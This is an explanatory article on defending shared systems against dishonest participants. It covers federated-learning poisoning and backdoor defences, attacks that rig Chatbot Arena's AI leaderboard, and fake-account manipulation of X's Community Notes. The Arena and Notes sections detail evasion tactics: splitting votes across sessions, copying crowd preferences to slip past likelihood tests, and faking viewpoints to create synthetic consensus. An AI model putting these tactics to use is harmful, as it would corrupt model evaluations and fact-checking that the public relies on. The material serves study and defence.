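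*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) compares each client with a reference instead of with other clients. The server builds this reference from its own small, clean dataset, typically 100 examples.

1. In each round, the server trains the current model on its own data and obtains an update g₀.
2. Client i sends the update gᵢ and gets the trust score sᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)). An update that points away from the server's gets zero.
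3. The server stretches or shrinks every client's update to the length of g₀, so nobody gains influence by sending a huge one.
4. It averages the resized updates, using the trust scores as weights.

FLTrust can distinguish the two explanations for B and C in the earlier example. If the server's own update is (−28, 96), A scores 0.96 and the other two score zero. If it is (80, 60), A, B and C score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.94, and each gets between 26% and 40% of the weight. FoolsGold would have excluded B and C in both cases.

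A client's score depends only on its own update and the server's, so an imitator can't lower it. The method also works well when clients come and go, because it needs no history and a newcomer can have full influence from the first round.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The clients' data differed, with half of each category going to one group of ten clients and the rest spread over the others. These are the percentages of test images that the final model classified correctly:

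| Attack | Plain average | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 75 | 82 |
| Label flipping | 79 | 55 | 82 |
| Updates designed to defeat the median | 19 | 25 | 80 |
| Updates designed to defeat FLTrust | 10 | 18 | 80 |
| Backdoor | 10 | 75 | 82 |

The backdoor worked on 100% of its target images under plain averaging and on 96% under the median, but on only 2% under FLTrust. The clients still improved accuracy on MNIST, from 79% for a model trained only on the server's 100 examples to 95% when they took part.

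Extra identities still increase an attacker's influence. If honest clients score 0.4 on average and fakes score 0.2, 200 fakes match the weight of 100 honest clients. But no number of fakes can make the combined update point away from the server's, because every update with nonzero weight points at least partly in the server's direction. In tests on MNIST where every client had the same mix of digits, the model stayed 96% accurate even when 60% of clients were malicious and colluded.

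Judging updates against the server's data can also be unfair to clients with unusual data. Fung and colleagues tried an older check called Reject on Negative Influence, which rejects an update if it makes the model worse on the server's test data. Their test data covered all ten digits evenly, but each client held examples of only one digit. The check rejected nine of the ten honest clients in every round, along with all five attackers. FLTrust's comparison of directions is less strict, but it still gives zero weight to an honest client whose update points away from the server's. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works well as long as the server's data don't differ too much from the clients' combined data.

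### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Results from different papers are hard to compare because they use different attacks and data, so Zhang and colleagues built a common benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defences.

FLTrust has done better than FoolsGold in recent tests. *XFED* (2026) introduced an attack in which malicious clients don't coordinate. On MNIST, FoolsGold did badly when there were few attackers, better as their number grew, and worse again when they made up a large share of the clients. The attack was more damaging than earlier ones against almost every defence except FLTrust, including in a simulation with 50,000 clients.

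Label flipping, in which clients train on wrong labels, remains difficult to defend against. *FoggyTrust* (2026) divided 100 clients into groups of ten and applied FLTrust within each group. This helped against malicious updates designed directly by the attacker, but not against label flipping on CIFAR-10 or on pictures of clothing. Label flipping produces updates that look plausible and are consistent with one another, and a group of ten leaves little room for scoring errors.

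*Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested attacks over 50 rounds of training on pictures. In the label-flipping test, the attackers marked circles as donuts:

| Attack | Malicious clients | Plain average | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 30%, with 64% of the circle pictures | Attack has an effect | Effect removed |
| Label flipping | 100% | 80% of circles misread by round 7 | 80% misread by round 9 |
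| Backdoor | Up to 50% | – | Works on less than 4.1% of target pictures |

Label flipping had no effect when half the clients were malicious, even under plain averaging, because the malicious clients happened to hold fewer of the circle pictures. The attackers' share of the relevant data mattered more than their share of the clients, as it did when two fake clients overpowered the only honest client with any 1s. A server therefore can't determine how exposed a rare category is from the number of malicious clients alone.

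### Small errors repeated over many rounds

Methods that look at one round at a time can also miss an attacker whose updates are wrong by less than the normal variation between honest updates. Honest updates vary by chance because each client trains on a random batch of its data. The attacker's errors point the same way every round, so they add up.

Suppose honest updates to one parameter average 1 and attackers' updates average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The server flags every client whose updates so far average less than 0.5.

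| Rounds observed | Honest clients flagged | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 16% | 16% |
| 16 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 36 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the attackers halve the error, the server needs four times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy. Client sampling lengthens the wait further, because a server that samples 1% of its clients in each round takes 1,600 rounds on average to sample a given client 16 times. Many clients will have left by then.

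Karimireddy and colleagues proved that memory is necessary. Their theorem covers every method whose result stays the same if someone reshuffles the updates among the clients in each round, which includes the median and Krum. Given enough attackers, there are learning problems on which any such method keeps an error of at least the order of

δσ²/μ

however long training lasts. Here δ is the attackers' share of the clients, σ² is the variance of honest updates, and μ measures how sharply the error rises away from the best model. The theorem doesn't directly cover FLTrust, which has trusted data from outside. But FLTrust's own guarantee also leaves an error that more rounds can't remove, and reducing it takes more trusted examples.

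Their remedy is *worker momentum*. Each client sends a running average of its gradients, the raw changes suggested by each batch of data:

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁

With β at 0.9, momentum averages roughly the last ten gradients. Chance variation largely cancels out, so honest clients' messages lie closer together and attackers' messages are harder to disguise. The server combines the messages with a robust rule, such as one that pulls in any message too far from the previous round's result. On CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, momentum generally improved every robust rule tested.

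The client keeps its own running average, so the server doesn't have to link one round to the next. But honest clients must stay long enough for the averaging to work. In the published algorithm, the running average starts at zero, so with β at 0.9, a client that joins during training first sends a message with only a tenth of the usual magnitude, rising to 65% after ten rounds. This handicap for honest newcomers resembles the dues in Friedman and Resnick's game, but an attacker can avoid it by sending whatever it likes. A client that the server rarely samples has a different problem, because most of its average comes from much older versions of the model.

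### When different clients misbehave in each round

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the same clients are malicious throughout. If different clients can misbehave in each round, their limit applies to every method, including momentum. They suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some identification, which amounts to requiring persistent identities.

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, found a way to rely less on the past. Their method, DynaBRO, collects more evidence within each round. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. Each client then computes 2ᴶ gradients on the current model. The server combines the clients' results robustly three times, using one gradient from each client, then half of them, then all of them. If the three results are ĝ⁰, ĝᴶ⁻¹ and ĝᴶ, the update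 is

ĝ⁰ + 2ᴶ(ĝᴶ − ĝᴶ⁻¹)

On average, this is nearly as accurate as having every client compute a very large batch in every round. Because large batches are rare, the average number of gradients a client computes per round grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, that average is about nine, though about one round in 512 requires 512 gradients, which could be a heavy load for a phone.

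Because nothing carries over, attackers gain nothing by changing identities between rounds. Changes in the middle of a round can do harm because a client then sends a mix of honest and dishonest gradients. DynaBRO therefore falls back to ĝ⁰ if the last two results differ too much. This check lets it tolerate mid-round changes in about √T of T rounds, or around 100 in 10,000, without learning much more slowly. An attacker who changes identities in about √T rounds can defeat momentum.

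Dorfman and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST with 17 clients, eight of them malicious at any time. Momentum with β at 0.99, which averages over about 100 rounds, failed when the malicious set changed every 100 rounds. With β at 0.9, it still worked when the set changed every 20 rounds. DynaBRO was stable at every rate of change they tried, even without its check. On CIFAR-10, momentum did slightly better when few clients misbehaved at once, but DynaBRO did much better when malicious clients sometimes formed a majority.

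The guarantee assumes that all clients draw from the same data, which is rarely true of phones. It also assumes that most clients in every round are honest, but a round can fail this condition by chance when the server samples clients. If 30% of a very large population is malicious and the server samples 20 clients, attackers make up at least half the sample in about one round in 21. With 100 clients per round, this happens about once in 45,000 rounds. But if an attacker can register enough free identities to become a majority of the population, a larger sample makes it more likely that the attacker controls the round.

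## Anonymous voters on Chatbot Arena

DynaBRO makes up for missing histories by collecting more evidence in each round. A website that lets people vote without an account can't collect as much from each voter, because most cast a few votes and leave. Chatbot Arena (renamed Arena in early 2026), which ranks AI models by popular vote, has had this problem since it opened in April 2023.

A visitor types in any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in the first nine months. A later dataset holds 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users, or about 3.5 per user.

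### Ratings and accounts

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking from paired comparisons. If models A and B have ratings a and b, the model gives A this chance of winning a vote against B:

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A lead of 0.85, or 147 points on the chess-style scale that Arena displays, means that A wins 70% of the time. Arena computes the ratings that best fit all the votes together. Votes on rarely matched models count for more, but a vote's weight doesn't depend on who cast it. Arena either counts a suspected manipulator's votes in full or excludes them.

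According to Arena's *FAQ*, people may vote as often as they like, but only votes cast before the models' names appear affect the ranking. Rules updated in April 2026 require a login to chat with a chosen model, compare two named models, or make images or videos. Blind text battles are not on the list, and visitors can still use the site logged out, with lower usage limits. It is unclear from the rules whether logged-out votes count towards the ranking. Opening an account requires only a Google login or an email address, though temporary addresses don't work.

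### The original anomaly test

Chiang and colleagues proposed a test that treats each IP address as one user and compares its votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. Each new vote gets a p-value, which measures how unusual it would be for an ordinary voter:

p = (1 + past votes at least as favourable to the second model) / (1 + all past votes on the pair)

Suppose 99 people have already compared A with B, and nine of them preferred B. A new vote for B then has a p-value of (1 + 9)/(1 + 99) = 0.1. The test combines a user's first j votes into one number,

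M = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

and flags the user if M exceeds a limit that rises with j. At a significance level α of 0.1, the limit is 15.0 for three votes and 18.2 for four. Three votes like the one for B give an M of 13.8 and four give 18.4, so the fourth vote would trigger a flag.

The test checks each user at only five random points in their first 100 votes, so that an attacker can't time good behaviour to pass. But someone who leaves after four votes has less than a 20% chance of being checked.

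The published formula also misses two kinds of unusual voting. A vote for the first model in a pair always has a p-value of 1, however unusual it is, so it adds nothing to M. If more than about 37% of past voters preferred the second model, votes for it raise M more slowly than the limit rises, so the formula would never flag a user who always chose the second model over an equally popular first one.

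To evaluate the test, Chiang and colleagues picked 25 anomalous users by hand, such as people who had typed "hi" 100 times, and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. At α = 0.1, the test flagged 13 of the anomalous users (a detection rate of 52%) and one of the normal users (a false-positive rate of 4%). The paper's figure of 90% "true positive" refers to the share of flags that were correct, 13 of 14. That share would be much lower on the real site if anomalous users were rare.

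With only 25 normal users, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 20%. The anomalous users were easy to detect because they were not trying to hide, but the test still missed those who behaved oddly only some of the time, as an attacker using camouflage would.

### How evidence grows with each vote

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with the platform's developers on better defences. They proposed a *likelihood test*, which asks how probable a user's whole series of votes would be if the user were honest:

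1. From past votes, the operator estimates the probability that an honest user would cast each of the votes.
2. It multiplies these probabilities together to get the likelihood L, and computes T = −2 ln L. A high T means an unlikely series.
3. It simulates many honest users with the same number of votes and computes T for each of them.
4. It flags the real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a T at least as high.

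The 1% is the test's *significance level*. It caps the false-positive rate, provided that honest users vote as the operator has estimated.

For example, suppose every battle is between a favourite and an underdog, and honest voters choose the favourite 70% of the time. An attacker who cares about neither model votes at random. A session's T rises with the number of underdog votes it contains.

| Votes in session | Underdog votes needed for a flag | Honest voters flagged | Random voters flagged |
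|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No number is enough | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 20 | 12 | 0.5% | 25% |
| 50 | 24 | 0.6% | 66% |
| 100 | 42 | 0.7% | 96% |

After three votes, the test can't flag anyone, because 2.7% of honest voters pick the underdog three times in a row. Raising the significance level to 3% would let the test flag these voters, but it would catch only one random voter in eight. It would also flag nearly 13,000 honest voters if all 477,322 users in the dataset had cast three votes honestly.

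An attacker who wants to cast 1,000 votes can therefore avoid detection by splitting them across many sessions. If the attacker uses ten sessions of 100 votes, only about 44 votes survive the test on average. With 100 sessions of ten votes, about 945 survive, and with 334 sessions of three votes or fewer, all 1,000 survive. The votes contain the same evidence in each case, but the operator can combine it only if it knows which sessions belong together.

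Long sessions can get honest people with unusual tastes flagged. Someone who sincerely prefers the underdog 40% of the time has a 38% chance of being flagged after 100 votes. Some disagreement with the crowd is normal even among careful judges. When Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to check the facts in 160 battles, the students agreed with the original voters only 73% to 83% of the time.

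### How many votes an attack needs

To help a particular model, an attacker has to recognise its answers without seeing its name. Huang and colleagues found that a simple program could do this more than 95% of the time by comparing the words in the answers. They then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard built from the dataset of about 1.7 million votes. The simulated attacker voted only in battles where it classified an answer as the target model's, and skipped the rest.

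| Model and move | Votes cast | Battles started |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o, 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

Six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 votes each. Casting the votes for each of those moves took between 10,000 and 60,000 battles, because the leaderboard has 129 models and each appears in only about 1.6% of battles. GPT-4o was the hardest to move because it already had 77,509 votes, about four times as many as GPT-4o mini. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. Raising the lowest-ranked model four places took 381 votes.

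The attack requires many battles, so the operator can limit how many each session starts. With a limit of 100, raising Gemini by one place would take 450 sessions, each containing only one or two votes for the target.

### Copying the crowd

An attacker who starts 100 battles and votes in only one or two stands out, and so does one who votes at random in the rest. But the attacker can use the public ratings to work out how an ordinary voter would probably choose, and vote that way whenever the target is absent. In the earlier example, this means choosing the underdog 30% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that attackers who did this easily avoided the likelihood test.

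The copied votes barely change the ranking, since they match the crowd's existing preferences. The attacker uses them to hide the few votes that matter among ordinary ones. Those few votes may not look odd either. If honest voters already prefer the target half the time, a vote for it is no more surprising than a vote against it.

Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly wrong ratings. The operator keeps the true ratings, adds random noise to them and shows visitors the result. An attacker who copies the published ratings then copies the errors too, and the operator knows what they are. This allows a *likelihood-ratio test*, based on

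Λ = probability of the votes if the user is copying the published ratings / probability of the votes if the user is honest

According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, no other test with the same false-positive rate catches more of these attackers.

Suppose honest voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, but the published ratings imply that they prefer B 60% of the time. Each vote for B multiplies Λ by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for A divides it by 1.5. A copying attacker needs about 57 votes on pairs like this to bring Λ to 100, a value that honest voters reach at most 1% of the time. Short sessions are therefore hard to judge, and votes on pairs whose published ratings are nearly right add almost no evidence.

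The noise makes the leaderboard less accurate. Reversing A and B in this example means shifting their ratings by 141 points relative to each other, and noise that large would also put many other models in the wrong order. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, more noise made attackers easier to detect but moved models further from their true ranks.

The method also requires the true ratings to stay secret. If each visitor saw different random noise, an attacker with 100 identities could average the 100 versions and cut the error to about a tenth. Showing everyone the same noisy ratings would prevent this. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that the platform publishes its ranking code and some of its votes so that outsiders can audit the results. An attacker could use the code and votes to estimate the true ratings, so the operator would have to publish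 less.

### Using every battle

The attacker in these simulations doesn't use the 98% of battles in which the target doesn't appear. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that rigging votes in those battles can also raise the target's rating, because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the ratings together. Suppose the target has won 60% of its battles against B. If false votes in B's battles against other models raise B's rating, the target's rating rises too, because the fitted ratings must still reflect that 60%.

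Using the same 1.7 million votes, Min and colleagues found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. Their figure counts every battle the attacker takes part in, so it should be compared with the tens of thousands of battles in the earlier simulations rather than the hundreds of votes. Larger moves still took many votes. In an idealised test where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 votes raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker rigged only the target's battles.

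They also tried several defences:

- Suspending users who gave the same response many times in a row removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent. An attacker can avoid this by varying its responses.
- The likelihood test caught attackers who voted at random, and also one of the two new strategies. But when about 20% of that strategy's votes were ordinary ones, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of its gain. The other strategy was hard to detect even without any disguise.
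- A filter on single votes discarded any vote for a model that the existing ratings gave little chance of winning.

The filter doesn't need to link votes to a user, so splitting an attack among many accounts doesn't defeat it. When the filter discarded only votes against favourites with more than a 90% chance of winning, the two new strategies still gained ten and nine places. With the cut-off at 70%, they gained six and seven.

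This filter also distorts honest results. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, a 70% cut-off discards every new vote for B, and A appears to win every new battle. Improvement in a model would therefore be hard to detect. This is the confirmation bias that Muller and colleagues warned about.

### The price of an attack

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

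Here N is the number of actions, m is the number each account can take before the operator limits or detects it, and ⌈N/m⌉ is the number of accounts needed, rounded up. The other terms are the price of an account, the price of an action, and the one-off cost of building the program that recognises the target. That program cost at most $440, or $2.20 for each of 200 prompts. Without defences, a single account could take all N actions at almost no further cost, so the attack would cost about $440.

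Limiting how many battles each account can start makes the attack more expensive. Putting Gemini first takes 45,000 battles. Assuming an account costs $1 and solving a CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent, the attack would cost $1,385 in total if each account could start 50 battles, which would require 900 accounts. It would cost $9,485 if each account could start only five. But a limit of five would also stop honest enthusiasts from voting more.

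Rejecting repeated prompts would be a stronger defence against an attacker who had to spend another $2.20 on recognising the target's answer to each new prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 battles. It may do less against the program built by Min and colleagues, which also worked on prompts it had not seen before. For each of three models on the real site, the program identified 22 to 30 of 30 answers to such prompts. A company promoting its own model has an even easier task, since it can keep a record of the model's answers or hide a marker in them.

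All these attacks were simulations, and none affected the real leaderboard. Both groups warned the platform in 2024. In the paper by Huang and colleagues, the platform said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking up to that time. It already used bot protection, limits on use and a check for malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such measures only make attacks more expensive, since a rich attacker could hire many real people to vote.

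### Close races

An attack needs very few votes when two models are nearly tied. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that adding nine well-chosen votes to a set of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first. Reversing three existing votes or removing five had the same effect, but they chose those votes with full knowledge of the data, and an attacker can't edit other people's votes.

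Such a small lead means little, and a ranking can disregard it. Chiang and colleagues rank one model above another only if the margins of error around the models' ratings don't overlap. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required such a clear lead, altering a ranking took 13 times as many changes, on average across several sets of comparisons.

This result also matters for vote filters, because removing the wrong five honest votes could change the leader, just as an attack could. In the same study, 30 random changes barely affected the overall order, so the main danger is a filter that wrongly removes votes mostly from people with similar tastes.

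### Arena's filters since 2025

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several changes to how the platform filters votes. In July 2025 Arena tightened its limit on votes from the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, without announcing the threshold or the error rates. When it applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings hardly changed.

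Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from blind battles that it inserts into some ordinary chats with a chosen model. Those chats require a login, so Arena can link these votes to an account. The votes were biased towards the answer on the left, and Arena corrected for this by adding a term to the rating model, without distrusting any individual voter.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that the ratings are still open to manipulation. In simulations on about 100,000 public Arena votes, many models could rise two or three places if under 2% of the votes were rigged. In the simpler of the paper's two voting strategies, most of the rigged votes went against the crowd's preference, so a likelihood test might catch them in long sessions.

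They also describe a method that needs no false votes. Models differ in how well they handle particular languages and subjects, so an attacker can write every prompt in a language the favoured model handles unusually well, then vote honestly for the better answer. These votes would look normal if the operator compared them with earlier ones on prompts in the same language.

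## Note raters on X's Community Notes

Arena has to judge most of its voters on three or four votes. Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X (formerly Twitter), has much longer records. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu et al., 2025) reports 133 million ratings from about 1.15 million raters by June 2025, an average of about 115 each. X uses these records to estimate each rater's viewpoint and looks for notes that have support from raters with opposing viewpoints.

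A note is a short comment, usually with a link to a source, that a contributor proposes for a post that may mislead. Other contributors rate the note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. If the note scores high enough, it gets Helpful status and everyone who sees the post sees it. Most notes never reach that status. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2025, 7.9% of notes had Helpful status, 4.0% had Not Helpful status, and the other 88.1% were waiting for more ratings.

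Raters' accounts can last for years, but they are cheap. X accepts raters only if their account is at least six months old and has a verified phone number from a trusted carrier. Selvam and colleagues put the cost of keeping an account at about $3 a month, the price of a prepaid American phone plan.

### The scoring model

The system started in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first it recommended a note when 84% of its ratings were Helpful, a rule that a coordinated group could exploit by voting together. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement, which predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as

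μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The terms are:

- μ, the global mean, which reflects how readily raters in general mark notes Helpful
- iᵤ, the rater's leniency
- iₙ, the note's quality
- fᵤ·fₙ, the rater's viewpoint times the note's viewpoint.

A viewpoint is a number above or below zero. When the rater's and note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The system searches for the set of numbers that best fits all the ratings at once, a technique called matrix factorization. It uses no labels for who is on the left or the right. X shows notes whose quality is above 0.40. According to Truong and colleagues, the note's viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

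The effect is easiest to see for a single note when the raters' numbers are already known. Let the global mean and every rater's leniency be 0.17, which are typical values on X. Subtracting both leaves 0.66 for a Helpful rating and −0.34 for a Not Helpful one. The system plots these against the raters' viewpoints and fits a straight line. The slope of the line is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero is the note's quality. The fit minimises

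average squared error + 0.15·iₙ² + 0.03·fₙ²

The last two terms are penalties that keep the numbers small when there is little evidence. The penalty on quality is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint, so when both could explain the ratings, the model attributes them mostly to viewpoint.

Here are three notes with 70 ratings each, about the average on X. Every rater has a viewpoint of 0.5 or −0.5.

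| Note | Helpful ratings from raters at 0.5 | Helpful ratings from raters at −0.5 | Share Helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 70 | No raters | 100% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| B | 63 of 63 | 0 of 7 | 90% | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| C | 32 of 35 | 28 of 35 | 86% | 0.10 | 0.45 |

X would show only C, the least popular of the three. Adding more supporters at 0.5 would never lift A above 0.30, so an attacker gains little from many fake accounts that appear to think alike. Unlike similar clients under FoolsGold, the raters at 0.5 keep their full influence on every note where the other side agrees with them.

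The method depends on the learned viewpoints matching real divisions, and they mostly do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared them with independent estimates of political position in 13 countries. Given two posts whose notes have viewpoints of opposite sign, one could tell which was which from the posters' political positions about 81% of the time. The learned axis usually ran close to left and right, but in Japan and Brazil it also reflected attitudes to elites. Wojcik and colleagues showed notes to survey respondents and found that those chosen by the model had broader appeal across political affiliations than those chosen by the 84% rule.

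### The helpfulness filter

The model corrects for viewpoint and leniency, but not for raters who are careless or dishonest. X deals with them by scoring the notes twice. The first round gives the notes a provisional status, and the second leaves out raters who disagreed with the results too often. An early version of the documentation, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, defines a rater's score as

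(s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of the rater's *valid* ratings, s is how many of them matched the note's final status, and h is the number of notes the rater marked Helpful that others judged to be extreme harassment or abuse. A rating is valid only if the note ends up Helpful or Not Helpful and the rater rated it before the result was known. The rating must also come within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X then publishes all ratings, and anyone could improve their record by copying old results.

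Raters influence the second round only if they have a score of at least 0.66, at least ten ratings in all and at least one valid rating. Those who also write notes must meet two further conditions on how others rated their notes.

A rater with 20 valid ratings has to match 14 outcomes to pass. Someone who matches 90% of the time will almost certainly pass, and someone who matches half the time has a 6% chance of passing. But an honest person who matches 70% of the time has a 39% chance of failing after 20 valid ratings and a 16% chance after 100. Newcomers with a single valid rating pass if it matches and fail if it doesn't, though one result is almost no evidence of how often they will match.

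This method scores raters by agreement, much like the methods for paid labellers, but it compares their ratings with an outcome that needed support from both sides, though the raters themselves still produced that outcome.

### When bad raters shift the consensus

To find out how often the algorithm is right, Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated data, so that they knew each note's true quality. They simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with 1.84 million ratings distributed as they are on X.

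The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In an easy test, where 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, it failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. In the realistic simulations, where notes averaged about 92 ratings, Truong and colleagues report that 30–40% of helpful notes went unpublished in the baseline condition, although elsewhere they describe the share as above 40% in all conditions. That share exceeded 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those published were unhelpful.

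They then added uncoordinated bad raters, who judged unhelpful notes honestly but tended to reverse their ratings of helpful ones. When these raters made up less than about 10% of the total, the filter removed most of them, or the few it missed did little harm. At about 12%, if they misbehaved consistently, the system published only unhelpful notes. Truong and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

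The line-fitting example shows why such a small minority can be enough. A note whose support is spread evenly across viewpoints needs about 80% Helpful ratings to reach a quality of 0.40. If 90% of honest raters rate it Helpful and bad raters never do, the note just passes with 11% bad raters, when 80.1% of all ratings are Helpful, but fails with 12%, when the share drops to 79.2%.

The filter then loses the evidence it relied on. A bad rater might mark ten helpful notes and ten unhelpful ones all as Not Helpful. If the system classifies all 20 notes correctly, the rater has matched only ten of the 20 outcomes, and the filter removes that rater. But if the ten helpful notes never get a final status, the ratings on them are no longer valid, and the rater's record becomes ten out of ten. If some of the helpful notes end up as Not Helpful, the honest raters who supported them lose points. Colluding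 labellers needed a majority to do this, but on Community Notes a small minority is enough because a note needs so much support to pass.

In another set of simulations, coordinated raters attacked only helpful notes with one viewpoint and rated everything else honestly. Once they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed every targeted note and left the other side's notes unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from one side, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. A sudden fall in the number of notes published for one side might reveal such a group. However, the operator would have to know which side each note belongs to, and the algorithm's estimates of that become less accurate during an attack.

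An attacker would need about 157,000 new accounts, costing about $470,000 a month, to make up 12% of raters on the real site. These figures could overstate the difficulty, because an attack depends on the share of ratings on the targeted notes. In the simulations, bad raters were a random sample, but real activity is very uneven. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small group of users, much more polarised than the rest, casts a disproportionate share of all ratings.

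### Pressure to agree

A note's final status also affects what honest raters are allowed to do. In September 2022, X introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches that status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes, which gives them a reason to predict the result instead of stating their own opinion.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for signs that raters did this. Among 1,202 raters active both before and after the change, the correlation between their actual ratings and the ratings their viewpoints would suggest fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Across all raters, the share on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

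This would be expected if people were learning to agree with the majority, but the evidence is observational. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and the membership was changing. Alimohammadi and colleagues partly address the change in membership by comparing early users with newcomers. The early users' viewpoints shifted further, which is hard to explain by new arrivals alone.

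One proposal weights raters by consistency instead of agreement. The system would first fit the usual model, then measure how far each person's ratings typically fall from its predictions. If a rater's average squared error is σ², their weight is 1/σ². Someone whose ratings are typically 0.2 away from the prediction has a weight of 25, and someone who is 0.4 away has a weight of 6.25. A person who reliably dislikes notes from the other side is predictable and keeps their influence, even if they are always in the minority. On data from July 2023 to June 2024, this weighting reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%.

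A model can predict ratings well without distinguishing honest ones from dishonest ones. An attacker who knows the model can make an account highly predictable by always choosing the rating the model predicts for a particular viewpoint. Under consistency weighting, that account could have more influence than an honest person who judges each note separately.

### Manufacturing agreement across groups

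People can also attack the present system by choosing ratings to fit a viewpoint. The model infers viewpoints entirely from past ratings, so one person can give several accounts rating histories that make them look like political opponents. When these accounts later support the same note, the model counts their support as agreement between groups that usually disagree. Selvam and colleagues call this *synthetic consensus*.

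X publishes the Community Notes code and, after 48 hours, all the ratings, so an attacker doesn't have to guess how the system works. In a simulation with real data, 100 false accounts that each rated 100 notes ended up with viewpoints spread between −0.4 and 0.4, a range that covers much of the real population.

The model's resistance to one-sided support also makes it vulnerable to accounts that fake a viewpoint. The rarer a viewpoint is among a note's supporters, the more a supporting rating from it raises the note's quality, whether or not it is genuine. In the earlier example, 70 people at 0.5 gave note A a quality of only 0.28, and five more at the same viewpoint would barely change it. Five accounts that appear to be at −0.4 would raise it to about 0.44, enough to pass.

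Selvam and colleagues calculated how many extra ratings it would take to push recent notes over the threshold. They left out notes older than two weeks, whose status X has locked. These are the percentages that needed fewer than ten:

| Note's quality before the attack | Attackers' viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Attackers' viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (the Not Helpful threshold) | 0% | 0% |
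| Below 0.13 (the lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes not yet Helpful) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The headline figure of 10.7% assumes that attackers can reach the most extreme viewpoints. The figure is 7% with the viewpoints that the simulated accounts actually reached. Notes that the crowd clearly rejected were safe in both cases.

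The analysis also showed that a Not Helpful rating can raise a note's quality in the model. If someone at viewpoint 1 marks note A Not Helpful, its quality rises from 0.28 to 0.33. The line had sloped upwards towards the supporters' side, and a Not Helpful rating from far out on that side flattens it. The model then attributes less of the note's support to partisanship and more to quality.

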